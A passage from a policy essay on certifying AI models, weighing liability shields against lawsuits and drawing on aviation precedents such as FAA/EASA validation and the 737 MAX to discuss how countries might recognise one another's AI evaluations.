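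If victims could always make the developer pay in full, the filter would save the company $10 million a year, and the company would buy it. But lawsuits over misuse are hard to win because a criminal's decision comes between the developer's actions and the harm. If victims recovered their losses one time in five, the filter would save only $2 million a year, and the company would not buy it. The filter makes financial sense only if the developer expects to pay for at least half of the damage.

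This helps Ball's case. If lawsuits deter so little, the public gives up little by trading them away, and a certificate that requires the filter would get it installed. The public loses from the trade if lawsuits deter more than they appear to, or if the certifier hasn't thought of the filter. A certified developer would then have no legal reason to think of the filter either, because the certificate protects the developer without it. AI certifiers are likely to overlook a lot in the early years.

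Lawsuits also uncover information, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. A regulator might learn more from a developer's messages about a safeguard it decided not to install than from the certifier's report. A legal shield that ended cases at the start would end them before developers had to hand over such documents.

The United States has tried such a trade before. Under a 2002 law, companies that sell anti-terrorism products or services can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for certification, which gives them strong protection from lawsuits after an attack. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people at a concert below. The concert's security contractor was certified. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, was not, but in 2018 it sued more than 1,000 of the victims, asking courts to rule that the contractor's certification protected MGM too. MGM settled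 for $800 million, so no court decided the question. AI developers' business partners would be tempted to try the same thing, so a statute should specify whom a certificate protects.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. This would give developers much of the protection in Ball's scheme without requiring a certificate. That is worse for the public, because developers would owe nothing in return. It would also remove the main reason to join Ball's scheme.

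Anthropic's 2024 idea is a safer place to start. For the first several years, a certificate could count as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could try to rebut, much as a type certificate does in a suit like Sikkelee's. Congress could strengthen the protection later if certified developers had fewer serious incidents than others. Under the 1994 aircraft law, a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly concealed relevant safety information from the FAA and the hidden fault caused the harm. An AI developer that withheld a test result from its certifier should lose its protection in the same way.

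Even if the legal protection were well designed, companies that had it would have a strong reason to defend a voluntary scheme against a binding one that didn't offer it.

### Approval in another country

Even if Congress persuaded every state to accept a federal certificate, it would not bind the EU or China. Aviation has two arrangements for getting certificates accepted abroad. One is the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates for visiting aircraft if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. An American airliner can therefore land in Paris without French regulators inspecting its design.

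Selling the design to European airlines takes another step, called validation, in which EASA, the EU's regulator, issues its own type certificate. Under a US-EU agreement that took effect in 2011, EASA concentrates on novel features and on points where its rules differ from the FAA's, and relies on the FAA's findings for the rest. It accepts some simple approvals without further review. The FAA does the same for Airbus designs. This saves years of duplicated testing, but it works only while each authority trusts the other's work.

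The 737 MAX weakened that belief. EASA had validated the aircraft in 2017 without discovering the danger in its flight software. After the second crash, in March 2019, EASA grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, delegating nothing to the FAA, and carried out a wider review of the design. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021 and China's regulator until December 2021. The agreement between the FAA and EASA survived, but EASA now took less on trust from the FAA.

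Governments have begun something similar for AI. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and ten governments formed an international network of such institutes. In joint exercises, the network's members found that small choices in how a test is run could change a model's score. They have shared methods and results, but no country has agreed to treat another's evaluation as its own approval, and there is no international minimum standard for evaluations.

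Countries should find it easier to recognize some foreign tests than others. A model's weights are the same in every country, so a competent British test of whether a model can design a pathogen should be good enough for Canada. How well safeguards work depends more on where people use them. A filter that catches dangerous requests in English may miss them in Thai, so Thailand would have to check the filter itself. This resembles validation in aviation, in which the second authority looks mainly at what is different.

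Final verdicts will be the hardest part of certification for countries to accept from one another. The FRONTIER Act would have evaluators judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Most of the profits might go to American shareholders while the risk fell on everyone, so a foreign government would be entitled to weigh the benefits and risks again for itself. Secrecy is another obstacle. EASA can ask to see the evidence behind an FAA finding, but American tests of what models can do in cyberattacks are classified, and few governments would accept a result from a test they could not examine. Close allies might share the tests, but most countries would be left out.

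A government can also recognise another government's rules without a treaty. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not go that far, but SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to accept reports made under federal rules that it judges at least as strict as California's. The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this does not extend to the general-purpose models that most certification proposals cover.

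Any wider agreement should preserve regulators' power to suspend a foreign product without waiting for the authority that approved it, as EASA did in March 2019. A European regulator could order the developer of a model on American servers to stop serving European customers. But it could not stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack a European hospital, so it would also need a way to reach the American officials who could stop it.
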